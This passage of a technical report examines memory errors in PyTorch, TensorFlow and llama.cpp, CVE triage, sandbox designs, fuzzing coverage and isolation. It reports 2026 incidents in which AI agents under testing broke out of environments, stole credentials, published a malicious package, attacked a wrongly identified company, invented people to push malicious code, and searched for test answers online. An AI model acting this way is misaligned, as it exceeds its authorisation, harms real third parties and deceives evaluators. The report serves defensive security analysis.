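- OSV's *PyTorch is vulnerable to memory corruption through its torch.jit.script function* (2025) describes CVE-2025-3000 as "critical", but gives it scores of 5.3 and 1.9, which are medium and low.
- OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) covers an internal check in llama.cpp that an attacker can make fail. Such a failure normally just stops the program, yet the score of 7.5 assumes a serious leak of data and no interruption at all.
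- stack.watch lists a TensorFlow CVE from 2025 for random numerical results. Its weakness type is "Embedded Malicious Code", which is meant for code that somebody planted deliberately.
- Corgea lists a PyTorch advisory with a score of 9.8 that has since been withdrawn.

Sometimes the maintainers' view appears only in a vulnerability record's references. Chainguard's *CGA-7g5x-59ff-38q2* (2025), which describes a PyTorch flaw that lets a local user crash the program, links to the part of PyTorch's policy that covers untrusted models, so a person who reads only the score would miss that context. In other cases there is no response to link to. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18581* (2026), llama.cpp's developers had not answered a report about a failed check in the code that reads chat templates. That code is outside the directories their policy covers.

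People who run these libraries can't rely on the CVE list to decide what to patch first, because it omits serious bugs, such as the one in `_remove_batch_dim`, and includes crashes that only the program's own user can cause.

### Evidence of real attacks

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. According to *ggml-org llama.cpp Vulnerabilities*, a page from an automated tracker, none of the 13 llama.cpp CVEs it listed in mid-2026 was in that catalogue. The tracker also lists public exploits for all 13, but an "exploit" in such a database may be only a file or script that crashes the program, and llama.cpp's developers require such a file or script with every report.

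CVE-2025-3000 in PyTorch is a similar case. OffSeq's *PyTorch torch.jit.script memory corruption (CVE-2025-3000)* reports a public exploit but no known attacks that use it. An attacker would need local access to the machine, so there's little reason to expect many attempts.

The lack of known attacks is only slightly reassuring, because the catalogue includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. A victim could easily mistake a failed attempt for an ordinary crash, and a successful read leaves little trace. Attackers have also had simpler options. A checkpoint that uses pickle to run a command works every time a careless user loads it, whereas an exploit for a memory error has to get past address randomisation and often depends on the exact library version. If safer file formats prevent pickle attacks, memory errors will become more attractive to attackers.

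### Handling the flood of reports in 2026

Triage takes skilled people, and language models have made it much easier to produce reports that need triage. In April 2026, Jeremy Stanley wrote on a public security mailing list of a "seemingly unending deluge" of vulnerability reports from researchers using these models (quoted in Greg, 2026). Stanley was describing open-source software in general, but llama.cpp's developers have also tightened their rules.

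An earlier version of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* let people use AI to find flaws and write reports if they disclosed it and checked the result thoroughly. The policy from early 2026 rejects reports written exclusively by AI and requires a working proof of concept. ngxson proposed the change to the list of covered code under the title "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". The change was rushed, and the developer who merged it called it urgent afterwards.

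It is sensible to require a proof of concept, because a maintainer can run it under a sanitizer and quickly dismiss a bug that doesn't exist. The requirement will filter out fewer reports as models get better at writing proofs of concept. A proof of concept also can't show who could trigger the bug in practice, and working that out is the slow part of the decision.

Maintainers disagree about what else to change. Projects usually keep a report secret, or under embargo, until a fix is ready. A message published by Openwall (2026) describes a project that allows embargoes of up to 90 days and whose processes are "bursting at the seams". Overworked coordinators were breaking embargoes by accident, and developers were pasting secret reports into public AI services for help. The writer considers publishing every report on arrival so that more people could work on the fixes. Greg objects that this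 wouldn't lighten the load or produce fixes any sooner, and that it would force companies into more emergency work, which is expensive and should be kept for real emergencies.

Secrecy is also less useful than it used to be. The LWN article *LLM-driven security reports disrupt coordinated disclosure* reports that different researchers now find the same flaw while it is still under embargo. If two researchers can find it within weeks of each other, an attacker with the same tools may well have found it too.

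## Why library bugs matter when a model runs untrusted code

A library bug matters for security to the extent that it lets code cross a trust boundary it could not already cross. For example, if a script already has permission to open a file, a memory error that leaks the file's contents gives it nothing new.

The comparison matters more now that many products let a language model write code and run it immediately. The model might use PyTorch to train a small network or analyse a table of measurements. The product's operators seldom read the code before it runs, so they depend on the boundaries that contain it.

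### What lies beyond the boundaries

The model's weights (its parameters) are usually the most valuable thing on an inference server. Anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without its developer's filters. The server's memory also holds the conversations it is handling, which may belong to many users. The code a model runs is usually in a sandbox on a different machine, or at least in a separate process, so a memory error in the sandbox's copy of PyTorch can't directly reach the weights or the conversations.

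Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are often easier to reach. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to return the file in which Linux lists a program's settings, which included credentials for the company's production systems. Agents then collected keys for its cloud accounts, private network, code repositories and messaging platform, and downloaded four private repositories. They went from running commands on one worker to having administrative control across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

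SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* repeats the old lesson that credentials "turn a foothold into a breach". The size of a leak caused by a memory error is therefore a poor guide to its importance. An out-of-bounds read that returns a hundred bytes can give an attacker access to another machine if those bytes include a key.

### Five arrangements

How much a library bug adds depends mostly on where the library runs and what else is in the same process.

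| Arrangement | What the untrusted code can do already | What a memory error in the library adds |
|---|---|---|
| A code tool with its own copy of the library, inside a sandbox | Run any program and read any file in the sandbox | Almost nothing |
| An interpreter that offers only library functions | Calculate with data it supplies | Possibly everything the interpreter's process has permission to do |
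| A sandbox with access to a shared GPU | Run any program in the sandbox and its own code on the GPU | Almost nothing, but a bug in the GPU's driver could expose the whole machine |
| Sandboxed code that sends tensors or files to a service outside | Make ordinary requests | Data from the service's memory, and possibly control of the service |
| A server that runs models supplied by several customers | Run whatever operations the model format allows | Other customers' data and weights, if they share a process |

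### A code tool with its own copy of the library

Python comes with the `ctypes` module, which can call native functions and read or write any address in its own process that the operating system allows. Code in an ordinary sandbox can therefore corrupt its own memory in a few lines, without a bug in any library. It can usually also download or compile a native program and run it. An error like the one in TensorFlow's EditDistance gives the code a clumsier way to corrupt memory. Even if the code takes complete control of the TensorFlow process, it has the same files, network connection and user account as before.

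This is the best argument against alarm over the bug counts from fuzzing. Most fuzzers for PyTorch and TensorFlow imitate a Python script with unusual arguments, and a code tool is the obvious place for a model to run such a script. The argument is right for code that the sandbox already allows to run. To secure a code tool against such code, a company should work on the sandbox and leave bugs in the operators to the library's maintainers.

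The harm from a library bug depends partly on what access the attacker already had. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a dataset from the web, and the file exploits a memory error in the library that loads it. Whoever made the file had no access to the sandbox before and can now run code there. That could expose documents the user has uploaded and any credentials the agent holds. However, the same person might get the same access without a memory error, by hiding instructions in the file for the agent to follow.

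"Almost nothing" is also accurate only if the sandbox holds nothing worth having. During the July intrusion, an agent gained full control inside a customer's container on Modal, a cloud service that runs other people's code. It got in through an application that required no login. Modal told OpenAI that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", so the boundary around the container held. But the container had an internet connection, and the agents used it to relay traffic and to run code inside Hugging Face. Untrusted code in a sandbox with open network access therefore has something valuable even without exploiting a bug.

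### An interpreter that offers only library functions

Some products let a model run calculations but not arbitrary code. They accept only expressions built from a fixed set of library functions and provide no way to open a file, contact another computer or start a program. The code can only do arithmetic on data it supplies.

A memory error can remove this limit, because the interpreter and the library share a process. An out-of-bounds read could return another user's data, or an address that makes a later attack more reliable. A suitable write could let the code do anything the process has permission to do. If the operator also tightly sandboxes the process, the code still has to escape the sandbox, but it now has as much freedom as it would in an ordinary code tool.

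The bugs that operator fuzzers find matter most when untrusted code runs in a restricted interpreter. Such code can choose every size and index and make any number of calls in any order, whereas users of a document search service normally can't choose the shapes of its tensors. For instance, PyTorch's `_remove_batch_dim` wrote a number chosen by the caller without checking the position it was writing to. This bug adds little in an ordinary sandbox, where code can already write to memory more easily with `ctypes`, but in a restricted interpreter it could give code otherwise limited to arithmetic full access to the process.

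The risk also depends on which functions the interpreter offers. IvySyn's scripts call bindings that most users never see, so an interpreter that exposed only documented functions would block some of the crashes these scripts cause.

Restricted languages have other weaknesses, which are often easier to exploit. Hugging Face's servers took expressions from strangers' datasets and evaluated them in Jinja2, a language for filling in text templates. According to OpenAI, an agent wrote an expression that ran an operating-system command on one of these servers. The expression worked without corrupting any memory, because nothing restricted what the template language could access.

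### A sandbox with access to a shared GPU

Code in a sandbox with a GPU can normally write and run its own GPU kernels. A faulty pooling kernel in PyTorch therefore gives that code no new abilities, and the same reasoning applies to a faulty CPU kernel. Each GPU program has its own page tables, so a stray write from one program should not reach another's memory.

To use the GPU, however, the code needs access to its driver, part of which runs inside the operating-system kernel. Containers on one machine share that kernel, so a memory error there can expose all of them. OSV lists an example in AMD's driver for GPU computing, CVE-2026-43206. A function in the driver writes a fixed number of bytes to a buffer without checking that the buffer is big enough. An unprivileged program can pass it a small buffer, and the driver then writes past the end, into the operating-system kernel's memory. OSV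 describes the possible result as privilege escalation, meaning an ordinary program could gain an administrator's powers.

The shared GPU increases the risk, but fuzzing PyTorch will do little to reduce it. GPU-Fuzz generates arguments for operators such as convolution, and those arguments are unlikely to reach a driver function that sets up notifications between programs and the GPU. Testing that function requires fuzzing the driver's own interface.

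The risk is different if the sandbox can't run its own GPU code and has to send operations to another process. That process may serve several sandboxes, so a memory error in one of its kernels could affect all of them.

### Sandboxed code that sends tensors or files to a service outside

When sandboxed code sends a file to a service, the library that reads the file runs in the service's process, with the service's permissions. The code can already make ordinary requests and receive the answers, but a memory error in the library might also let it read the service's memory, and a severe one might let it run code in that process. vLLM's mishandling of malformed embeddings and the copying flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server are both errors of this type.

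The sender controls only the data, so exploitation is harder than in a restricted interpreter. An out-of-bounds read also leaks nothing unless the service sends back what it read. Hugging Face's dataset servers did this because they show people the contents of uploaded datasets. On 11 July, an agent uploaded an HDF5 file that made a production server read past a heap buffer and return a limited amount of the neighbouring memory.

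Operators can create this arrangement without thinking of it as a service. A company might have a model train a classifier in a sandbox, then copy the checkpoint to an ordinary machine to measure its accuracy. The script that loads the checkpoint runs outside the sandbox, but the untrusted code controlled every byte of the file. Before PyTorch 2.10.0, the errors in the `weights_only` reader could have let such a file corrupt memory on the second machine. Programs that display plots, unpack archives or preview images produced by sandboxed code are exposed to the same kind of risk.

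OpenAI's agents got out of their environment through a supporting service. The environment had no direct internet connection, but it included Artifactory, a JFrog server that supplied software packages. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in how Artifactory checked access tokens, forwarded requests and unpacked Ruby packages. A sanitizer would not have caught these logic errors, but they still support the point that every service the sandbox can reach is part of its boundary.

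### A server that runs several customers' models

Some companies run models that their customers upload. If one process loads them all, each customer's weights and data are in the same memory as everyone else's.

How much a memory error helps an attacker depends on what the model format already allows. Operations in a TensorFlow model can read and write files, so on a server with no other protection, a malicious customer could read other people's files without finding a bug. If a format holds only parameters and a fixed description of the network, a customer can do much less without a bug, so a memory error helps more. For example, an overflow in a GGUF loader could let a customer who would otherwise only be able to supply numbers read another customer's prompts.

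When customers share a service, even a null-pointer dereference interrupts it for all of them. Silent corruption could be worse. A kernel that writes a few numbers into another customer's weights could make that customer's model less accurate without producing an error message.

If the company runs each customer's models in a separate, sandboxed process, a customer gains much less by taking that process over. They then control only a copy of the library that was already running their own models, as in a code tool.

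### Where the untrusted code comes from

The simplest source of untrusted code is the user, who may paste in code for the model to run or describe what they want and let the model write it. On a public service, some users will be attackers. The operator can train the model to refuse obvious attacks, but a script that calls a pooling function with an unusual window size looks much like a student's mistake.

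Untrusted code also arrives in packages. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which a fictional company's installation instructions named a Python package that didn't exist. Claude Mythos 5, the model under test, noticed this and published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so it was available, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package's hidden code sent the company's credentials to Claude, which used them to get into more of the company's systems.

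In this case a model was the attacker, but agents that write software are also likely victims. They install packages frequently, often just because a document mentions them. A malicious package can run any code as soon as the agent installs it, so an attacker needs a memory error only to escape the sandbox.

A web page, document or log can contain instructions that a model mistakes for its user's. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) reports three such flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, since fixed, that put users' private data at risk. In two of them, the hostile text could reach Gemini through its logs or a person's search history, where few users would think to look. *Incident Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that planted instructions where it expected other AI coding tools to find and follow them. The person who writes such instructions may never have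 had an account with the service that runs the code.

Finally, a model may mistakenly pass a negative length to an operator or build tensors with incompatible shapes, much as a fuzzer does. The `torch.combinations` request that exhausted a computer's memory in FlashFuzz's tests would be easy to make by accident. Such mistakes can damage other people's work if the code runs in a shared process instead of a private sandbox, where they would affect only the model's own work.

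A model can also misjudge what it has permission to do. Anthropic describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Models under test have also sometimes taken unauthorised routes when the intended one failed. An operator can't reliably tell these sources apart when the code runs, so it is sensible to treat everything an agent runs as untrusted.

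### How well models find and exploit memory errors

Turning a crash into a working attack takes considerable skill, which has protected many faulty programs, but that protection is weakening. ExploitGym, a set of tests that Willison (2026) traces to a paper published on 11 May 2026, measures whether AI agents can produce working exploits. This is a much stricter standard than in fuzzing, where a crash counts as success.

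OpenAI ran ExploitGym in isolated containers. It turned off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous security work, and gave some of the agents far more time to reason than its products allow. Over many attempts, different models solved 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) at least once.

This is an upper limit on what the models could do together, and no single model necessarily solved all 700. Some of the correct answers may have come from cheating, since OpenAI found that agents in these tests were looking for the solutions online. But ExploitGym suggests that some tasks may be impossible, so the unsolved fifth may overstate the models' limitations. The total also does not separate memory errors from other flaws.

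According to OpenAI's timeline of the incident, on 19 July agents developed an exploit for a memory error in BFD, a library in the GNU binutils package that reads compiled program files, and used it to complete their task. Like a model loader, BFD takes sizes and positions from a file that somebody else may have written. However, about 45 minutes earlier, an agent had gained full control of a container in the same set of challenges, so it is unclear whether the exploit would have worked without that help.

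The other case involved the Linux kernel. Agents noticed that the machine they were running on, a real one outside the designed exercise, had a known kernel flaw, CVE-2026-53362. They downloaded a public exploit, adapted it to that machine and used it to get out of a container. Adapting an exploit is easier than writing one from scratch, but a public exploit often fails on a system that differs slightly from the one its author used.

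Anthropic's choice of tests also suggests how quickly models are getting better at hacking. In February 2025 it was testing Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. By the time of Claude Mythos 5, it was using CyberGym and ExploitBench, which test whether models can find new vulnerabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had called the first Mythos model "strikingly capable" at hacking and released it only to a small group of trusted organisations. The restricted release had a commercial cost, which makes Anthropic's description easier to believe, although a company's description of its own product is still weaker evidence than a test score.

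None of these results measures how well a model can exploit PyTorch or TensorFlow, but they make it unwise to dismiss an out-of-bounds write just because nobody has built an exploit for it yet. If a model can write an exploit in hours that once took a specialist weeks, many more bugs become worth exploiting. However, even a skilled attacker can rarely use a null-pointer dereference to do more than cause a crash, and even a very good PyTorch exploit gains a model almost nothing in a sandbox where it can already run any code.

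### The testing incidents of July to September 2026

Several organisations disclosed in these months that models under cybersecurity testing had entered or targeted real systems. The table covers three sets of disclosures.

| Who ran the tests | How the models reached the internet | What they did or used there | Memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Flaws in Artifactory | Exposed credentials, a feature of HDF5, a template expression | One in the processing of HDF5 files, and one in the Linux operating-system kernel |
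| Anthropic | A connection left open by mistake | Weak passwords, unprotected services, a malicious package | None in the three incidents disclosed in July |
| AISI | A connection allowed on purpose | Fake identities, malicious code contributions | None reported |

Meta also disclosed a breach in August. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), Meta said its model had exploited "a security vulnerability in a third-party service". This description is too general to tell whether the flaw was a memory error or something else, such as a weak password check.

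The over-read on Hugging Face's server is the one clear case of a memory error in code that processes data files for machine learning. OpenAI doesn't identify the faulty code, which could be in the HDF5 library, in a Python package that uses it or in Hugging Face's own software. Yegorov and colleagues had already found an out-of-bounds read in HDF5 by fuzzing, but nothing links that bug to the July 2026 over-read.

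The over-read contributed little to the intrusion. These are the main events on 11 July, in UTC:

- At 04:38, Hugging Face's server opened an agent's HDF5 file and returned its own settings, including credentials.
- At 05:04, an agent shared credentials from Hugging Face with other agents.
- At 15:04, an agent confirmed that the over-read worked.
- At 16:07, an agent used the template expression to run its first command on a server.

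The agents had therefore held working credentials for about ten hours before they gained anything from the memory error. The file they used at 04:38 was valid. HDF5 lets a dataset refer to data stored in another file, and their dataset referred to a file on Hugging Face's server. Heber (2026), the executive director of the group that maintains HDF5, writes that this feature worked as documented. Heber's account does not mention the over-read. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible, attributes the first commands to two other weaknesses, the template expression and a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset.

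The over-read gave the agents only some neighbouring memory beyond what they could already get by reading files. It would have mattered more on a server that refused references to outside files and did not evaluate template expressions, where it could have been the only way to learn anything about the process.

The Linux flaw added far more because it was in the boundary itself. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-53362* describes an out-of-bounds write in the code that assembles outgoing network packets. In some cases, the code made one part of a packet's buffer too small, overstated the size of another part by the same amount, and then copied data into the small part. In OpenAI's research environment, the agents used this flaw to get from one container to full control of the machine underneath, and from there into connected systems. All of this happened inside OpenAI and played no part in the attack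 on Hugging Face.

Claude needed no such skill in Anthropic's incidents. The evaluation partner's machines had an internet connection that neither company knew about, and the prompts told Claude there was none. Anthropic writes that in the first three incidents Claude used basic techniques and "did not find or exploit any complex vulnerabilities". In its September 2026 alignment assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic had not yet investigated the fourth incident in the same depth. A later, wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

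AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to argue for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI had given the agents internet access, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox.

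These incidents are not good evidence that models rarely use memory errors, because most of the agents had an open connection, a weak password or a leaked key available, and any of those is quicker and more reliable than corrupting memory. Even so, one agent developed the over-read in a system whose credentials other agents had been sharing since that morning. When many agents work in parallel, some will try the harder route even while an easy one is open, and an operator who closes the easy routes should expect more agents to try it.

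## Preventing the errors and containing the damage

Developers can prevent a memory error by rejecting the bad value before it reaches the kernel. If they forget a check, a fuzzer may find the gap before users do. A safer file format or programming language can turn the remaining errors into ordinary crashes, and a sandbox can limit what an error exposes until developers fix it.

### Checks before the kernel runs

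In C and C++, a multiplication that wraps round gives no warning, so the code has to test for it. One way is to divide first. In the earlier example of an array with 65,537 rows and 65,536 columns, the code can divide the largest unsigned 32-bit integer by the number of columns:

4,294,967,295 / 65,536 = 65,535, rounded down.

An array this wide can have at most 65,535 rows of one-byte elements, so the code can reject a request for 65,537 rows before allocating memory. The GCC and Clang compilers also provide a built-in function that multiplies two integers and reports whether the result overflowed.

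These checks add almost no running time. A four-dimensional tensor needs about four checked multiplications, after which its kernel may do millions of unchecked ones. Finding every calculation that needs a check is harder. llama.cpp's first patch for its GGUF reader, for example, missed a similar overflow in the same function. Sending every size calculation through one shared function helps because a mistake there, though it affects the whole program, can be fixed in one place.

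Bounds checks inside a kernel are more expensive because they run for every element. Each one adds a comparison, and it may stop the compiler from processing several elements in one instruction. A kernel that visits elements in a regular pattern can avoid most of this cost by checking only the last position. For 4 rows and 5 columns, that is row 3, column 4:

3 × 5 + 4 = 19.

This is below 20, the number of elements, so one check covers the whole loop.

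The shortcut doesn't work if the positions come from the data, as they do in EditDistance and in sparse tensors, so the code has to examine every index. PyTorch leaves this check off by default for sparse tensors, which is how a malformed request could corrupt vLLM's memory. A program could reasonably skip the check for tensors it built itself and run it for any tensor that arrives from outside. CuSafe's average slowdown of 13% gives a rough idea of how much checking every access slows GPU code.

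Checks can also be skipped because of where they are placed. TensorFlow puts some argument checks in the functions that work out an operator's output shape before the operator runs. According to TensorFlow's security policy, eager mode, which runs each operation immediately and is the default in version 2, skips these functions and their checks. The policy rates the risk as low because an attacker would need to control the model, and it recommends against serving models in eager mode. That reasoning doesn't hold for a restricted interpreter, where untrusted code chooses the arguments. A check in the operator's kernel works in both eager and graph mode.

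### What continuous fuzzing covers

When a project changes every day, any day's changes can introduce a new memory error. Continuous fuzzing services such as Google's OSS-Fuzz therefore keep testing the latest code. According to the Python developer guide, OSS-Fuzz keeps a new report private until the bug is resolved or 90 days have passed, then publishes it. A related tool, CIFuzz, runs the project's fuzzing harnesses on proposed changes before developers accept them.

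OSS-Fuzz's coverage reports show how much of a project it misses. Fuzz Introspector (2026), an automatic analysis of llama.cpp from 12 April, lists six harnesses. The table gives the number of functions each harness could reach and the share it actually ran.

| What the harness tests | Reachable functions | Share run |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a model | 1,103 | 5.5% |
| Loading a model, structured version | 1,103 | 5.5% |
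| Running a model | 1,521 | 22.7% |
| Rules that restrict a model's output format | 285 | 14.4% |
| Converting JSON descriptions into such rules | 675 | 76.3% |
| Chat templates | 17 | 70.6% |

Fuzzing covers the code that converts JSON well, but not the code that loads models. In the first harness, 7,449 of the 7,681 places where one function calls another lie behind a single point that the fuzzer never got past. The largest function behind that point allocates memory for the model's tensors. The fuzzer's files were probably too malformed to get that far.

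The harness for running a model got stuck at a similar point. It ran none of the code in the files that set up a model's calculations, so it apparently never ran a model. None of the six harnesses ran the main file of CPU kernels, and none could reach llama-server, the RPC server or any CUDA code. Fuzz Introspector suggests a new harness for the function that carries out a model's operations on the CPU. That function can reach 1,748 functions.

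The oss-security advisory on the GGUF reader appeared a month later, although three of the six harnesses are meant to reach that code. A project's presence on OSS-Fuzz is therefore weak evidence that its loaders are safe.

The figures for NumPy look even worse but are less informative. Fuzz Introspector (2025) found that six harnesses, which test file loaders, data types and dates, ran only 7 of 3,550 functions. The count appears to include only Python functions, while NumPy's memory errors would be in its C code. Fuzz Introspector also warns that it failed to trace the calls properly.

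TensorFlow's developers also write harnesses in Python. Each harness passes the fuzzer's data to one function, such as `tf.constant`, and leaves OSS-Fuzz to detect any failure (TensorFlow, 2021). An archived OSS-Fuzz settings file shows that these harnesses used libFuzzer with AddressSanitizer. The method is easy to follow, but it covers one function at a time, and the library has thousands.

PyTorch's fuzzing is harder to see from outside. One PyTorch code change, titled "fuzzing result", fixes a read outside a heap buffer in the software that runs models on phones. It includes a command for reproducing the crash with what looks like an internal tool, so Meta, where PyTorch began, probably fuzzes at least part of the library itself. PyTorch's *Add security guards to avoid crashes in torch::jit module* lists several crashes in the model loader that an outsider found with the Ivannikov Institute's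 fuzzing tools. The harnesses are in the institute's repository, so PyTorch depends on volunteers to keep running them.

Three things make these libraries hard to fuzz continuously. GPU kernels need a separate system with real GPUs and Compute Sanitizer. Large builds also break, as happened to TensorFlow's image and sound harnesses. And there are so many functions that even a short test of each takes a long time. Qin and colleagues' main search took about 14,500 hours, or

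14,500 / 24 ≈ 604 days

on one machine. A hundred machines could finish in about six days, but the code would have changed by then. Testing the functions affected by each change first, as CIFuzz does, makes better use of the time.

Someone also has to keep improving the harnesses. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes 29 new vulnerabilities in GStreamer, a media library that had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers and about 19% coverage. By comparison, OpenSSL, an encryption library, had 139 fuzzers, and bzip2, a compression library, had 93% coverage. Like a model loader, GStreamer reads complicated files from strangers. llama.cpp's loading harnesses cover even less of their code than GStreamer's did.

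### The safetensors format

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores no instructions, unlike pickle, and its loader needs far fewer calculations than a GGUF loader. Docs.rs' *Safetensors* describes the layout:

1. Eight bytes give the length of the header.
2. The header, in the text format JSON, lists each tensor's name, data type, shape, and start and end positions in the data.
3. The rest of the file is the tensors' raw numbers.

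The example in the documentation is a tensor of 16-bit numbers with shape (1, 16, 256). It takes up

1 × 16 × 256 × 2 = 8,192 bytes,

so its end position must be exactly 8,192 more than its start position. The loader also requires each tensor to start where the previous one ends. PyTorch points out that the header can't exceed 100 megabytes, which prevents a malformed file from exhausting memory while the loader reads it.

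The loader is written in Rust, which checks array accesses. If an index is out of range, a Rust program normally "panics", stopping in an orderly way rather than touching the neighbouring memory. Programmers can bypass this protection in blocks marked `unsafe`.

Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI paid for an outside audit before making safetensors their default format, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten problems, none of high severity. The reviewers found no `unsafe` code in the main library and only a little in the part that connects it to Python. They rated the library's memory safety "strong" but its arithmetic "weak".

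The loader multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking for overflow, and Rust's release builds do not check for it either. A tensor with 2³² rows and 2³² columns has 2⁶⁴ elements, one more than the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, so the product wraps round to 0. A file with no data would then have matched the calculated size and passed the check.

The same mistake in llama.cpp's GGUF reader led to reads and writes outside a buffer. Dahlgren and colleagues expected the mistake in safetensors to make the program panic when it used the tensor. An attacker could crash a service this way, which matters if many people share it, but could not read or overwrite memory.

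Rust didn't prevent the problem the auditors considered most notable, which was that the loader ignored any extra data at the end of a file. Someone could therefore append a second model in another format. One program would then load the first model while another loaded the second, so a security scanner might inspect a harmless model while the application ran a malicious one. To illustrate this, the auditors made their own report both a valid PDF and a valid ZIP archive.

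Two consultants carried out the audit in one week. About a month later, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems, including the overflow and the extra data. The tenth was that the loader accepted tensors with zero elements. The developers banned these, then had to allow them again because PyTorch and other libraries produce them. Such tensors need care. The copying flaw in llama.cpp's RPC server came from skipping a check on empty tensors.

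A safe format also doesn't make older files safe. The tool that converted PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors opened them with the unrestricted pickle reader, so a malicious checkpoint could run code during conversion. Hugging Face responded by adding a warning and a confirmation step. Doing such conversions in a sandbox is safer.

Other files supplied with a model can also be dangerous. *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild* (2025) classifies 529 CVEs in 77 projects related to language models. Of these, 28 involve unsafe loading of objects, mostly from pickle-based formats, and six involve memory errors in code that reads model files. Switching to safetensors would prevent most of the unsafe-loading attacks and make the memory errors rarer. It would not prevent another seven CVEs, in which a malicious prompt template could run code.

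### Libraries in memory-safe languages

Developers have also written whole machine-learning libraries in Rust, such as Hugging Face's Candle and the independent project Burn. Rust protects most of the code that handles shapes, files and memory in these libraries, but often not the heavy arithmetic. Candle runs CUDA kernels on Nvidia GPUs, and Burn can use PyTorch's C++ code for its calculations.

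A mistake in one of those kernels can corrupt memory, as it can in PyTorch. The Rust code that calls the kernel can check the shapes first, but a programmer has to write that check, and the compiler can't verify that it is complete. Ollama has the same weakness where its Go code calls C code.

Rewriting PyTorch's roughly 2,000 operators would take years and could introduce new bugs. File loaders and network interfaces are the best candidates for a rewrite because they are much smaller and receive data directly from strangers. They also do little arithmetic, so the extra checks hardly slow them down.

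### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

Isolation limits the damage from errors that nobody has found yet. Isolation methods differ mainly in how much of the host machine the untrusted code can still reach.

| Method | What the code shares with the host | What it needs to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | The operating-system kernel, and any files and network that its user account can reach | Often only the permissions it already has |
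| Container | The operating-system kernel | A flaw in that kernel, the container software or the settings |
| gVisor | The operating-system kernel, through a limited set of requests | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the host |
| Small virtual machine | The hypervisor and the processor | A flaw in one of these |

Running a single risky step in a separate process adds little overhead and is often enough protection. For example, a service could decode images in a process with no network connection and no credentials, then pass the tensor to the main program. A memory error in the decoder would expose little more than the image. The service would have to copy some extra data between processes and restrict the decoder's process, because an ordinary process has all the permissions of its user account.

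A container gives a program its own view of the files, network and other processes. It starts quickly and runs at nearly full speed, but every request to the operating system goes to the host's kernel. In OpenAI's July incident, agents escaped a container through a memory error in that kernel.

gVisor, from Google, handles most of those requests itself. It acts as a substitute operating-system kernel for the container, and it is written in Go, a memory-safe language. Code that exploits a flaw in gVisor still has to get past the restrictions that the host places on gVisor. The drawback is that programs slow down if they make many requests to the operating system, for instance by opening thousands of small files. Long calculations are hardly affected.

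A virtual machine isolates the code further by giving it its own operating system. A hypervisor, the software that divides a physical computer into virtual ones, separates the virtual machine from the host. Amazon's Firecracker creates very small virtual machines that start quickly enough for short jobs, though each one uses some memory for its own operating system. If the agents in the July incident had been running in a virtual machine, the Linux flaw would have given them control of only that machine, and they would have needed another flaw to reach the host.

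### Isolation failures on GPUs

Access to a GPU weakens most of these arrangements because GPU drivers have flaws, such as the overflow in AMD's driver. A container uses the host's driver directly, and gVisor has to forward many requests to it. An operator can instead give a virtual machine a whole GPU, so that the driver runs inside the virtual machine and a flaw in it is less dangerous. This is expensive because nobody else can use that GPU at the same time.

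Partitioning a GPU makes it cheaper to share. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides some of its data-centre GPUs into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units. One customer's program can't use up another's share, and a fault in one part shouldn't disturb the others. But customers in containers on the same host still share the host's GPU driver, so partitioning is most useful with virtual machines.

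TensorFlow's policy warns that programs sharing a GPU may also be able to infer each other's data through side channels, which are indirect signs such as timing. It adds that GPU bugs might let an attacker leave malicious code running after a job ends, and refers people who find such flaws to the manufacturer.

The most serious recent failure of GPU isolation came from a search-path flaw rather than a memory error. In July 2025, Nvidia disclosed the flaw in its Container Toolkit, which many cloud services use to give containers access to a GPU. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes it as a way for a malicious container to take full control of the host. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives it a score of 9.0 and classifies it as an untrusted search path, meaning that a program looks for files or code in a place an attacker can influence. In this case, the program ran with high privileges while it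 set up the container.

| Failure | Part at fault | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23266 | Nvidia's Container Toolkit | Logic error |
| CVE-2026-43206 | AMD's GPU driver | Memory error |
| CVE-2026-53362 | Linux operating-system kernel | Memory error |

A sanitizer would not have caught the toolkit's flaw, and a memory-safe language would not have prevented it. The flaw mainly endangered services that accept containers from their customers. In most code tools, the operator builds the container, so a model's code starts running only after the toolkit has finished. A virtual machine around each customer's container would have protected the host in either case.

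### Serving several customers with TensorFlow

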